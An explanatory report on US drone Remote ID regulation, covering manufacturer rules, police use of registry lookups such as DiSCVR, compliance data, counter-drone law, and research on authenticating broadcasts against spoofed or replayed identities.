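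The last way to comply is to fly without any Remote ID equipment in an FAA-recognised identification area, typically a model aircraft club's field. Only schools, colleges and FAA-recognised community organisations can apply to set one up, and approval lasts four years and can be renewed. The pilot and the drone must stay inside the area, and the pilot must keep the drone in sight. A pilot whose drone has Remote ID must leave it on even there.

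Many hobbyists complained that there would be too few of these areas, while the government of the District of Columbia objected that nothing would stop people from flying the same drones elsewhere. The FAA defended the areas partly because their boundaries are fixed, so an observer can tell from a drone's location whether it should be broadcasting. That would be impossible if the FAA exempted particular kinds of drone everywhere.

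The rules for pilots were still the same in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### What manufacturers must do

Much of Part 89 applies to manufacturers. When the FAA wrote the rule, more than 80% of the drones flown in the United States came from overseas, so most of these duties fell on foreign companies.

The manufacturer must first give each drone or module a serial number in a standard format that begins with a manufacturer code. Without this format, two companies could use the same serial number.

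The manufacturer must then send the FAA a declaration of compliance, which states that a model with a given range of serial numbers meets the technical requirements and identifies the method used to meet them. Anyone can propose a method, but the FAA has to accept it before a manufacturer can use it. The FAA chose this arrangement so it could specify results, such as how accurate a position must be, and leave the engineering to industry.

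The rule requires the manufacturer to commission regular independent audits and let the FAA inspect its factories and records, but it does not require the FAA to test each model itself. If the manufacturer discovers that its drones no longer comply, it has 15 days to notify the FAA and the public. The FAA can withdraw its acceptance of a declaration, after which pilots can no longer rely on that model's built-in equipment to fly legally.

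A standard drone must test its Remote ID equipment automatically before each flight, and the manufacturer must design it so that it cannot take off unless it is broadcasting. A module must also test itself and warn the pilot of a fault, but it does not have to prevent takeoff, so the pilot has to check it. DJI, a large Chinese drone manufacturer, objected that the takeoff lock moved responsibility from pilots to manufacturers and treated Americans as if they could not be trusted to follow the law. The FAA answered that the lock would help pilots do what the rule already required.

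The requirement for tamper resistance is much weaker. Manufacturers must design drones and modules in a way that "reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with Remote ID. The chip company Qualcomm suggested that a drone should record any tampering or stop working. The FAA left the choice to manufacturers and mentioned anti-tamper stickers as one cheap solution. A sticker can show that somebody has opened the case, but it cannot stop them or protect against changes to the software. As with ADS-B, the rules do not require authentication.

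### Why the data does not go over the internet

The FAA originally proposed that a standard drone broadcast its information and also send it over the internet to a private company called a Remote ID service supplier. The supplier would have kept the data for six months and passed it on where appropriate. The FAA also proposed a cheaper "limited" type of drone that would have used only the internet and could not have flown more than 400 feet from its controller.

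Supporters of the internet requirement included AT&T, Qualcomm and several drone companies. They pointed out that police could follow a drone without being close enough to pick up its signal, and that a supplier could check a drone's identity more thoroughly than a phone could. A supplier could also show the police more than it showed the public, which is hard to do with an open broadcast.

Some of the objections were practical. Many rural areas have poor mobile coverage, though they are some of the safest places to fly because few people are below. Commenters said adding a drone to a mobile data plan would typically cost $30 to $70 a month, on top of any subscription to the supplier. An attack that knocked the suppliers offline might ground thousands of drones at once, including those on emergency work. Others worried that companies would hold six months of records of where people had flown.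 The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, thought the benefits did not justify the cost and the loss of privacy.

The plan also depended on companies agreeing to provide the service at no cost to the government. Early in 2020 the FAA brought together prospective suppliers, who raised problems that it admitted it had not foreseen. For example, they would have needed to agree on technical specifications for exchanging data with drones that nobody had designed yet. The FAA dropped the internet requirement and concluded that a broadcast was enough "for the time being", given the kinds of flight it then allowed. It also dropped the limited type, because that depended entirely on the internet, and allowed add-on modules instead.

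These changes helped cut the rule's estimated net cost over ten years from $582 million to $227 million. The FAA estimated costs of $231 million and gave a dollar figure for only one saving, less than $4 million from spending less time on its own investigations, of which it had been opening about 2,000 a year. It expected other agencies to save time too, but it justified the rule mainly by safety and security benefits that it did not try to estimate in dollars.

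Without the suppliers, there is no central record of flights. A drone's message is available only to someone within range while the drone is transmitting, unless a nearby receiver happens to store it. Someone who comes home to a window broken by a drone cannot find out from the FAA which drones flew over the house that afternoon.

### Why most small drones may not use ADS-B

The FAA feared that the number of drones it expected could saturate the ADS-B radio frequencies, interfere with signals from crewed aircraft and leave ground receivers unable to pick them up. Since March 2021, pilots of small drones under Part 107 have needed special permission to use ADS-B or a transponder. A larger drone can use both if its pilot files a flight plan and stays in two-way contact with air traffic control. A drone that flies this way with ADS-B does not need Remote ID, because controllers already know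 about it.

ADS-B would have been a poor substitute for Remote ID because its messages have no field for the position of a pilot on the ground. They contain the aircraft's position, which matches the pilot's only when the pilot is on board.

### From a phone to a name

Remote ID messages do not include the owner's name or even the registration number marked on the outside of the drone. Some commenters suggested broadcasting that number, as a car displays its plate. The FAA rejected the idea because owners would have to enter the number themselves, which it expected to lead to mistakes and misuse. The serial number is already in the equipment when the owner buys it, so the owner only has to add it to the FAA's registry.

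A business pays $5 to register each of its drones, while a hobbyist pays $5 once for a registration that covers any number of drones. The FAA proposed ending the shared registration but kept it after hearing from the public. If a hobbyist owns four drones, all four can have the same registration number on the outside, so the number identifies the owner but not which drone somebody saw. Remote ID restores the link to a particular drone because the hobbyist has to list the serial number of each drone, or of each module, under the shared registration. The same serial number cannot appear on two registrations at once.

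When a hobbyist moves one module among several home-made drones, the broadcast still leads to the hobbyist but does not show which drone was flying, because the serial number belongs to the module. A business cannot share a module as freely, because each of its registrations covers one drone and the module's serial number can be on only one registration at a time.

Suppose a woman sees a drone hovering over a school playground. She opens a Remote ID app on her phone, which picks up the broadcast and shows the drone's serial number and its position on a map, 120 feet above the ground. A second marker shows the pilot's location, behind a supermarket two streets away. Anyone in range with a suitable phone can see all of this without giving a reason. If the drone used a Remote ID module, the second marker would instead show where the drone took off.

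She can't look up the drone's owner from the serial number, because only officials can connect it to the registry. She can give the number to the police, along with the time and both positions. An officer may be able to go straight to the supermarket and speak to the pilot without knowing the pilot's name. The drone has to keep broadcasting after it lands until the pilot shuts it down, partly because the FAA wanted to give the police more time to get there.

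If the pilot has gone, the police can ask the FAA to look up the serial number, though getting an answer can take time. The registry entry contains the owner's name, address, email address and telephone number, and the drone's make and model. If the owner is a company, the entry also names a representative. The police then have somebody to question, but as with a car, the owner may have lent the drone to whoever was flying it.

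The search could also end at the serial number. A standard drone broadcasts its number even if nobody has registered it, so the FAA might find no matching entry. The owner might also have mistyped the number or given a false name. Owners register online, and the rule does not require proof of identity. The police might still trace the drone through the manufacturer and the shop that sold it, but Part 89 does not require either to record who bought it.

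### No remote stop

Remote ID sends information in one direction, from the drone to nearby receivers. Neither a bystander nor a police officer can use a receiving app to send the drone away or land it. Part 89 gives nobody, including the FAA and the manufacturer, a way to take control of a drone or switch it off in flight. An officer can go to the pilot and order the drone down, but that works only if the pilot is there and obeys.

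If Remote ID fails during a flight, the rule relies on the pilot to respond. Both built-in equipment and modules must monitor themselves throughout the flight and warn the pilot of any malfunction. If the drone stops broadcasting, the pilot must land "as soon as practicable", which allows time to find a safe place. Some commenters feared that drones would cut their own power in mid-air. The FAA explained that the take-off lock applies only on the ground and that the pilot keeps control if the equipment fails later. Railway companies asked for exceptions for work such as disaster response, where landing might do more harm than continuing to fly without identification. The FAA refused to add any to the rule but said it could authorise such flights case by case.

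Losing the GPS signal does not count as a failure, so a pilot can keep flying even though the drone's messages no longer include its position. If the transmitter breaks, only the pilot gets a warning. People on the ground stop receiving messages and cannot tell whether the pilot is looking for somewhere to land or has decided to keep flying.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

In August 2025 the FAA proposed another set of rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, such as those that deliver packages or inspect long pipelines. Companies have generally needed individual waivers for these flights. Part 108 would replace the waivers with standard conditions, and a companion proposal, Part 146, would cover outside companies that provide services to drone operators, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

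Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July, and that the FAA was legally required to issue it by 7 December. The FAA had already missed an April deadline set by an executive order.

The proposal would add checks on the people involved in a flight before it takes place. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), certain staff would need a security assessment by the Transportation Security Administration, the agency that screens airline passengers. Operators would also have to keep detailed records and adopt cybersecurity policies.

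The proposal would also give pilots of crewed aircraft a new reason to broadcast their position. In some circumstances, pilots not doing so by ADS-B or a similar device would have to give way to a Part 108 drone. Ryan notes exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The idea was contentious enough that the FAA reopened public comments on it in January 2026. A later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

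Longer flights also make the existing broadcast less useful for finding the pilot. A delivery drone's pilot might be in a control room many miles away, too far for a bystander who received the position to walk over and speak to them. Add-on modules are unsuitable for such flights because they broadcast the take-off point rather than the pilot's position, and Part 89 requires pilots who use them to keep the drone in sight. The FAA put that restriction in Part 89 so that it would remain even if other rules began to allow longer flights.

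When the FAA dropped its internet requirement in 2021, it expected to return to the security problems of flights beyond the pilot's sight once it understood them better. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported in July that the final rule's contents were not yet public. Until the FAA publishes the rule, operators cannot be sure what identification these flights will require.

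## Has Remote ID made drone operators easier to find?

Remote ID has made it easier to find drone pilots who register and broadcast, especially since the FAA began giving police a faster way to look up owners. There is much less evidence that it helps police find anyone else. The main figures cover registrations, received messages and lookups, but not how many pilots the police found.

### The first year

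*Drones* (2024), an audit published in June by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how police were using Remote ID. GAO interviewed federal officials and 23 law enforcement and drone industry groups, choosing the groups partly because they sat on FAA committees. The groups were not a representative sample, so the audit can describe problems but can't be used to estimate how common they were.

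The state and local police GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had given police plenty of advice on flying their own drones, and a playbook for responding to drone incidents, but nothing on using Remote ID.

An officer who got a drone's serial number still had to ask the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program (LEAP) to look it up. In January 2024 the programme had 25 agents for the whole country, and they also helped with drug and smuggling cases. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, or about 700 for each agent. The FAA told GAO that agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO spoke to said relying on an agent would significantly delay their response. Police in one large city had expected to search the registry themselves once pilots had to comply with Remote ID, but found that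 they couldn't.

Some of the delay came from privacy rules. Until September 2023, the FAA's published policy let it share registration details with police when those details were relevant to the FAA's own enforcement, but not routinely for other investigations. After changing the policy, the FAA worked on an interface to the registry while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) worked on an app that would connect to the interface. The FAA had not started testing the interface because there was no app to connect, and DHS had not sent it a list of what police needed. Neither agency had a timeline for finishing.

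GAO did much of its audit before the FAA fully enforced the rule. The FAA had postponed penalties until March 2024 because add-on modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for identification areas, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study by a university research alliance. The audit is therefore better evidence about slow lookups than about how useful Remote ID would be once most pilots complied.

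### Mystery drones over New Jersey

In November and December 2024, people reported thousands of unexplained drones over New Jersey and nearby states. Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* reported at the time that local police still could not search the FAA's database themselves. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars. In January 2025 the White House said the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes.

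A faster lookup would have resolved some of these reports. An officer who received a broadcast from an authorised drone could have reassured residents the same evening, and could have checked a suspected airliner against ADS-B. But if a light in the sky sent no broadcast, the officer could not have told whether it was a star, a police drone permitted to fly without Remote ID, or a drone being flown illegally.

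Boston police had more success during the same weeks. On 14 December 2024, an officer using drone-monitoring equipment spotted a drone dangerously close to Logan Airport and located its operators on an island in the harbour. Police went there and arrested two men. The police described the equipment only in general terms, so it may have been reading Remote ID or another signal from the drone. Either way, they could go straight to the operators without first looking up a name.

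### DiSCVR

In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty*, which told the FAA to work towards giving federal, state and local agencies automatic, real-time access to the personal details linked to Remote ID signals. By January 2026 the FAA had shown GAO that it had developed its interface, the Drone Information for Safety, Compliance, Verification and Reporting (DiSCVR) tool.

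To use DiSCVR, an officer needs a number from a Remote ID broadcast or from the drone itself. The officer enters it into a website run by DHS, and DiSCVR checks it against the FAA's records and returns any match, including the owner's contact details. The officer can also search by place and date for permissions to fly in controlled airspace. *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight* (McNabb, March 2026) describes this combination of registration and authorisation records.

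*DiSCVR*, Zoldi's report from a public safety drone conference, describes a case in which Remote ID worked well. Campus police investigating a suspicious drone over a university used the DiSCVR tool to identify the operator. They phoned him at home and confirmed that he had permission for a mapping flight, so they did not have to send anyone to find him.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which uses DiSCVR to protect airports, told the conference that checks that once took hours or days now took minutes or hours. The agency had made about 10,000 queries. Zoldi does not report how many produced a name, or how many led officers to a pilot who had broken a rule.

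Most police still cannot use DiSCVR directly and, according to the FAA, go through a LEAP agent or a fusion centre, an office where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Direct access requires a DHS sponsor and an approved application. When Zoldi wrote, DiSCVR was active at 25 of the country's 78 fusion centres, and FAA officials were calling it a "soft rollout". Some special flight permissions did not appear in it, and a real-time version for officers to carry was still only an aim.

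The Department of Justice chose not to take part, according to GAO, and has no direct access to the FAA's drone records. The department includes the FBI, which local police may call when they see a suspicious drone.

GAO has closed two of its four recommendations. It accepted DiSCVR as fulfilling the recommendation to plan the interface. It closed the recommendation to help police use Remote ID after the FAA sent it slides from a March 2026 conference where officials had demonstrated the tool. The slides are evidence that the FAA now has material to teach police, but they don't establish that most police have learned it. The recommendation that DHS plan its app remains open, although DHS had expected to finish by August 2025. The recommendation about providing live drone data over a network is also open, and the FAA says its delayed rule on longer flights will address it.

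The FAA says DiSCVR's main benefit is helping police rule drones out. If a drone over a stadium belongs to a news company with permission to be there, officers can focus on another one. The FAA also warns that a missing record does not show that a flight is illegal, because some drones need no registration and the agency's records do not cover every flight.

### How many pilots comply?

The best national figures on compliance are registry counts that the FAA gave to ASSURE in April 2025. Owners had listed Remote ID equipment for 207,665 of 415,095 commercial registrations under Part 107 (50%) and 139,166 of 456,169 recreational registrations (31%). Most of the equipment was built into the drone, and the rest was add-on modules.

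These percentages do not measure how many drones were broadcasting. Some owners may have bought drones with built-in Remote ID and never added the serial numbers to their registrations. Others may have stopped flying, or flown only where they did not need the equipment. A recreational registration can also cover several drones, so the 31% is a share of registrations rather than of drones. Whatever their cause, the gaps are still a problem for police, because a lookup cannot match an unlisted serial number.

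One lawyer's count suggests that even registered serial numbers may be unreliable. Rupprecht Law checked 7,459 registered aircraft from DJI and three other manufacturers. About 62% (4,630) had serial numbers that did not match a manufacturer's declaration for built-in Remote ID, and only 18 of those matched a maker of add-on modules. The lawyer published the spreadsheet and asked readers to look for mistakes. Some owners could have entered the wrong number, and the four makes may not be typical of American drones, since some are known for crop-spraying models.

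To measure what share of flights broadcast Remote ID, researchers also need to detect the flights that don't. SkySafe, a company that sells drone-tracking services, can receive other drone signals as well as Remote ID. *Remote ID* (Jordan, 2023) reports that 7.5% of the flights SkySafe tracked in the United States in August 2023 were broadcasting Remote ID. By December the share was nearly 20%. Those figures predate the FAA's enforcement and probably understate compliance today. SkySafe also found that some manufacturers had put the wrong data in parts of the message, so a drone could broadcast without giving police usable information.

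ASSURE's own receivers could not produce a compliance rate because they detected only drones that were broadcasting Remote ID. Between November 2023 and November 2024, researchers used seven receivers at four places in Indiana and one in Florida, and counted 3,216 drones and more than 6,311 flights. Some of these drones were flying above the usual 400-foot limit, so Remote ID can expose pilots who broadcast while apparently breaking other rules. A follow-up study combines radio detection with registration data and surveys, but the summary of its 2025 results in ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* also gives no compliance rate and mentions continuing problems with data quality.

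### Someone has to be listening

A drone's Remote ID broadcast may stop before an officer arrives. ASSURE cites an FAA survey in which the median flight lasted ten minutes for recreational operators and about 20 for others. DiSCVR does not receive Remote ID signals, so it cannot help an officer who arrives after the drone has gone unless somebody recorded the serial number.

The broadcasts also have a short range. About two thirds of the messages ASSURE received came from drones within a mile of a receiver, and each further mile added only about 5%. If drones had been evenly spread and reception equally good everywhere, the ring between one and two miles away would have produced three times as many messages as the first mile, because it has three times the area. ASSURE did not test its receivers with drones at known distances, so the drop may partly reflect more drones flying near the receivers.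 The company that supplied the receivers estimates their range at about three nautical miles in cities and suburbs and seven in the countryside.

A city could install receivers in many places and save the broadcasts they pick up. ASSURE's receivers, for example, recorded the path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. But ASSURE concluded that pilots were harder to hold accountable because no single national network collected the broadcasts. Jordan made a similar complaint in 2023, though SkySafe would benefit if more agencies paid for receivers.

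### Detecting and intercepting drones

Police need separate legal authority to jam a drone's signals or take control of it, because doing so can break federal laws on aircraft and communications. For years Congress gave that authority only to the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security, and only for limited purposes, as the Department of Justice's *Advisory on the Application of Federal Laws to the Acquisition and Use* explained. Yet GAO reported that local police are expected to respond first to a drone near an airport, and it recommended that Congress consider changing the law for airports.

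Even detecting a drone could be legally risky for police. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), the Justice Department had earlier advised that police who used some detection equipment might be committing felonies under wiretapping and computer crime laws. The department did not settle the question for years.

In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which allows trained state and local police and prison staff to disable or take over threatening drones in certain circumstances. They also needed equipment they could lawfully use. *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, let companies import and sell counter-drone systems on an approved federal list before the systems had gone through its normal authorisation. A second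 order gave state and local agencies temporary permission to use the radio frequencies involved.

Training has been slower. Officers must qualify through the FBI's counter-drone centre in Huntsville, Alabama, which by July 2026 had trained staff from only 46 agencies in stopping drones. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, argue on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that a single training site creates an unnecessary bottleneck. The Department of Justice acknowledged in a memo that too few officers had completed the training to protect the large events planned for the following weeks and months. The new law protects only trained officers from prosecution, so the department used its discretion over prosecutions to encourage untrained officers to act in the meantime.

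On 24 November 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion on which drone detection methods are legal. It considered the Wiretap Act, which protects the contents of communications, and the Pen-Trap Statute, which restricts collecting other information about communications, such as the numbers a phone calls. IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026) reported that microphones, cameras, infrared sensors and radar generally break neither law, because they detect the drone itself rather than its communications.

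Police can generally receive Remote ID because the broadcasts are meant for the public, according to the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder's *Avala EE. UU. tecnologías para detectar drones*. The department said that whether police can receive other signals between a drone and its pilot depends on the equipment and the communication. Police therefore have the clearest legal authority to detect drones that identify themselves, and may need further legal advice before intercepting the control signal of a drone that does not.

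The opinion does not approve any method of stopping a drone. In *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026), Charles Werner, who runs a nonprofit for public safety drone users, called the opinion a "good first step" and said local police had struggled to make a case for more funding because they lacked data on drones in their area. Earlier that month, the Department of Transportation announced a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy equipment that detects or disables drones, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

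### What a slow lookup is worth

In an emergency, the pilot's position is more useful than a name, as it was in Boston. A name that arrives in 48 hours is too late to help decide whether to clear a crowded stadium when a drone is hovering over it, and even an hour is longer than most drone flights.

A slow lookup can still help with a fine or a prosecution if someone saved the serial number. In 2024 the FAA announced that it had proposed $341,413 in fines against 27 people for drone violations between October 2022 and June 2024. Most of that period came before the FAA began fully enforcing Remote ID, and the total doesn't show how investigators found these people.

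In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching New York's JFK airport. The plane landed safely, and an inspection found no damage, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The FAA opened an investigation. If a receiver on the ground had stored a broadcast from that place and time, investigators could wait two days for a name. Even instant access to the registry would not help police find the drone's operator without a stored broadcast.

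To judge whether Remote ID has made pilots easier to find, researchers would need to track a large set of drone complaints from the first call. They would record how often anyone received a serial number, how often it matched an owner, how long that took and whether police found the person flying. GAO's interviews, ASSURE's receivers and the TSA's count of queries each provide data on part of that process, but none covers a complaint from beginning to end.

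## Can false drone identities be prevented with signatures?

Police look up a drone by its serial number, but the US rule gives them no way to check that the number came from the drone it belongs to. Digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key, would make it much harder to invent or copy a registered drone's identity. They would not make a drone broadcast if it wasn't already doing so, or prevent it from signing a false position.

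### How a drone can mislead an investigator

A pilot who wants to stay anonymous can switch Remote ID off. Police who spot the drone then have no serial number or position for the pilot, but the missing signal does not lead them to the wrong person.

An invented serial number wastes more police time. The lookup finds no owner, and the police cannot tell whether somebody made the number up or an honest owner never registered it. There may not even be a drone. *RFC 9575*, a technical standard for drone identification by Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz, explains that a laptop or phone within radio range could send the same messages, and a receiver could not tell the difference.

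As with car plates, a copied serial number does more harm because looking it up leads to an innocent owner. The numbers are easy to collect, since most compliant drones broadcast their own. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari et al., 2026) also cites a 2022 data breach at DJI that exposed more than 80,000 drone IDs. Veara and colleagues describe how a smuggler might use a copied number to fly contraband into a prison. The prison's equipment would show an apparently compliant drone, and staff might hesitate to intercept it.

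Someone can also record a genuine message and replay it later. Veara and colleagues give the example of a stadium where drones may fly except during matches. If somebody records a drone's broadcasts on a day without a match and replays them during one, the owner appears to be breaking the law. The owner may struggle to prove otherwise, because no central record shows where the drone was and a radio message, unlike a traffic camera, provides no photograph.

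A drone can also broadcast its own serial number with a false position. *GhostBuster* (Keizer, Sciancalepore and Oligeri) considers a pilot who flies into a no-fly area while the drone reports a position outside it. Anyone watching a screen sees a law-abiding drone, so this may attract less attention than broadcasting nothing. A fake GPS signal transmitted nearby can also make an honest pilot's drone report a false position, as happened to airliners near Beirut. Police would then find the right owner but could accuse them of flying where they had not.

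Veara and colleagues tested in simulation how false Remote ID messages could affect other drones. Four drones flew between opposite corners of a 40-metre square and used each other's Remote ID messages to avoid collisions. When the researchers added messages from five drones that did not exist, all four real drones changed course to avoid them, but they reached their destinations without crashing. The simulation used a computer network instead of radio. The industry standard treats Remote ID as a security tool, not a way to avoid collisions, so the result matters more for future swarms than for the drones police look up now.

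Nobody knows how often people send false Remote ID messages. Sharifi and colleagues note that public databases of security flaws and attacks rarely include attacks on small drones.

### Why the US rule has no authentication

The FAA originally proposed requiring "cybersecurity protections" for drones' Remote ID messages, without specifying any. The requirement would have covered both the radio broadcast and the internet link to a supplier. When the agency dropped the internet link, it also dropped the cybersecurity requirement. In the published rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the FAA agreed with a hobbyist group that a radio broadcast raises no cybersecurity concerns.

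This makes sense if the worry is that somebody will break into a drone or a supplier's computers over the internet, but nobody has to break into anything to send a false broadcast. Some commenters had raised this problem. Airbus's drone traffic business wanted minimum standards for the authenticity of broadcasts, and a company called Ax Enterprize proposed a protocol to verify who sent a message and whether the drone was in a registry. The FAA did not answer these suggestions individually. It said its final requirements met the needs of Remote ID and left room for new technology.

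The Remote ID rule requires tamper resistance and error correction, but neither stops a stranger from broadcasting a false identity with a separate transmitter. The rule also bans encrypting the required parts of the message, but this does not rule out signatures, because a signed message can stay readable.

The industry's technical standard for Remote ID, ASTM F3411, leaves space for authentication data but does not fully define how to use it. It describes an optional service for verifying messages, which requires the observer to have an internet connection. Two newer designs use the same space and let an observer do some or all of the checking offline.

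### DRIP: an identifier made from a key

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, has developed the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). The RFC Editor's *RFC 9575 on DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols* announced the standard for signing broadcasts in June 2024.

Before flying, a drone needs a private key for signing messages and a matching public key for checking the signatures. The drone's identifier is a 128-bit tag that includes 64 bits from a hash of the public key, a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The rest of the tag mostly shows where in the system the drone is registered. Anyone can program somebody else's serial number into a transmitter, but someone who copies a tag and signs with a different key will fail the check, because that key does not produce the tag.

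Anyone can create a pair of keys, so a key on its own doesn't show who owns the drone. A registry therefore signs an endorsement, a short statement that a particular tag and public key belong together between two dates. A higher authority endorses the registry in the same way, and so on up to the top of the system.

*DRIP Entity Tag Authentication Formats & Protocols for Broadcast Remote ID* (Wiethuechter, 2024), a late draft of the standard, requires a drone in flight to broadcast the registry's endorsement of the drone's key at least once a minute, and the endorsements higher up the chain at least once every five minutes. At least once every five seconds, the drone must also sign and send something new that an observer can check, usually its latest position.

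If an officer's phone already has the public keys of the main registries, it can check the registry's signature on the drone's endorsement and learn the drone's public key. It then uses that key to check the signature on the latest position message. The officer, or other equipment, compares the signed position with where the drone actually is. If they differ too much, the standard requires the phone to reject the data even though the signature is valid. The phone does not need the internet for any of these steps.

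The comparison is also DRIP's main defence against replays. Anyone can record and rebroadcast an endorsement, but this is harmless because the endorsement only certifies the key. Replaying a position message is more dangerous, so each signature has an expiry time, which the standard suggests setting about two minutes after signing. Until then, a replay could still pass the signature check, but it would show where the drone was earlier, and an observer who can see the sky might notice that no drone is there.

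Signing takes up radio time. Older Bluetooth equipment can send only 25 bytes in each frame, or burst of data, but a DRIP signature alone is 64 bytes. To save space, a drone can send a signed list of short hashes of its recent messages instead of signing each one. Even then, in Wiethuechter's example, the drone has to send 18 frames a second instead of the usual eight. If the phone starts with only the key at the top of the system, it needs up to 136 seconds of perfect reception to collect the whole chain. That is manageable during a ten-minute flight but too long if the drone is only passing by.

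The draft also recommends colours for displaying the results. Green means the signature is valid and the content matches other evidence, and blue means the registry also checks who it registers. Purple means the phone has received some trusted messages and some that failed the checks, all under the same claimed identity. If someone copied a drone's identity while the real drone was flying nearby, the officer might see purple and know not to assume that the owner had sent all the messages.

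### TBRD: revealing each key a second late

TBRD, the system Veara and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces digital signatures in the broadcast with message authentication codes, which are much quicker to compute. The same key both makes and checks these codes, so if a drone gave its key to everyone who wanted to check its messages, any of them could forge new ones. To prevent this, TBRD uses an existing method called TESLA, in which the sender reveals each key only after receivers have stopped accepting new messages made with it.

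The pilot's phone prepares the keys before take-off. It picks a random number as the last key, puts it through a hash function to get the key before it, and repeats this back to K₀. Anyone who knows a key can work out all the earlier ones but none of the later ones. The phone sends K₀ and the flight's start time to a trusted server and loads the flight's keys onto the drone, which uses them in reverse order of creation.

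In second *i* of the flight, the drone sends its ordinary Remote ID messages, *Mᵢ*, followed by this authentication data:

*i* ‖ MAC(*Kᵢ*, *i* ‖ *Mᵢ*) ‖ *Kᵢ₋₁*

The symbol ‖ means "followed by", and MAC is the authentication code. The drone sends the number of the current second (4 bytes), an authentication code computed from that number and the drone's messages using the current key (32 bytes), and the previous second's key (32 bytes), for a total of 68 bytes.

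For a planned flight of five seconds, the phone picks K₅ at random and calculates K₄ to K₀. It keeps K₅ to itself and gives K₁ to K₄ to the drone, which sends the following:

| Second | Messages | Key used for the code | Key revealed | What a receiver can now check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M₁ | K₁ | K₀ | Nothing yet |
| 2 | M₂ | K₂ | K₁ | M₁ |
| 3 | M₃ | K₃ | K₂ | M₂ |
| 4 | M₄ | K₄ | K₃ | M₃ |

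In second 2, the receiver gets K₁ and uses it to recompute the code for M₁. If the codes match, nobody without K₁ could have written the message. The receiver then hashes K₁ once and compares the result with the K₀ on the server. A match shows that the key belongs to the registered flight. To check K₃, the receiver hashes it three times. If the receiver misses everything in second 2, it can still hash K₂ to get K₁ and check M₁. It can check M₄ only if the drone reveals K₄ in second 5.

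A forger who hears K₂ during the third second can compute a valid code for a false version of M₂, but by then the receiver should no longer accept messages that use K₂. The drone's and receiver's clocks must therefore match closely. A Wi-Fi transmitter also has to wait for a clear channel, which might delay a message into the next second, when its key is public. Veara and colleagues' prototype transmits only during part of each second to leave a margin.

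The receiver also has to wait a second before it can reject a forgery. This delay hardly matters to an investigator, but it could matter to a drone trying to avoid a collision.

In tests on an ESP32, a small processor common in add-on Remote ID modules, computing a code took about 10 milliseconds. Computing a digital signature took 1.2 seconds, which is too slow for a drone that must broadcast every second. The processor also drew less power while computing a code, so each code used about a two-hundredth of the energy of a signature. TBRD's authentication data took up 68 bytes, roughly half the signature's 139.

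The size comparison would be less favourable to TBRD if it were made against DRIP. Veara and colleagues chose a signature with a 512-bit key to match the theoretical strength of their codes. DRIP's 64-byte signatures are slightly smaller than TBRD's authentication data, although DRIP also has to send tags, expiry times and endorsements. Veara and colleagues did not time DRIP's signatures, so their 1.2-second result is not evidence that DRIP would be too slow.

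They also repeated their swarm simulation with TBRD and ten nonexistent drones. The simulated attacker understood the system and could make valid chains of keys, but could not register them with the server. The four real drones ignored all ten.

TBRD limits the damage from capturing a drone. The captor gets only the unused keys for the current flight, and the owner can tell the server to cancel them. If a drone instead uses a private signing key, someone who extracts it might be able to impersonate the drone on later flights, until its registry stops vouching for the key.

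The pilot's phone is a more attractive target. TBRD generates keys in a protected part of the phone's processor, and anyone who breaks into it can forge messages for the whole flight. Observers must also trust that the server records flights correctly and does not help an attacker. The design also needs a secure way to load keys onto the drone. The prototype does not have one, and the key file was moved by hand.

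The server would belong to a Remote ID service supplier, the kind of company the FAA removed from its rule in 2021. TBRD needs much less from suppliers than the FAA's original plan did. The drone doesn't have to stay online, and an observer can record messages and contact the server later. But somebody would still have to run the server, and the pilot would need a connection to register each flight.

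### Checking a position from signal strength

Receivers can test a drone's reported position without any keys, because radio signals weaken with distance. In GhostBuster, a system built by Keizer and colleagues, each receiver uses the strength of a Remote ID message to estimate its distance from the transmitter. A central computer combines the distances from several receivers to estimate the drone's position, and raises an alarm if this is too far from the position in the message. To avoid false alarms, the researchers set the threshold at the largest error they found when drones reported their true positions.

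The GhostBuster tests used recordings of three drones over a Dutch military site. With 12 receivers and five messages, GhostBuster detected 95% of false positions that were at least 364 metres from the true position for the easiest drone, and 1,175 metres for the hardest. With one receiver and nine messages, the false position had to be more than 2.5 kilometres away. The FAA requires a drone's reported position to be accurate to about 30 metres, so a pilot could report a position wrong by more than ten times that distance and probably escape detection.

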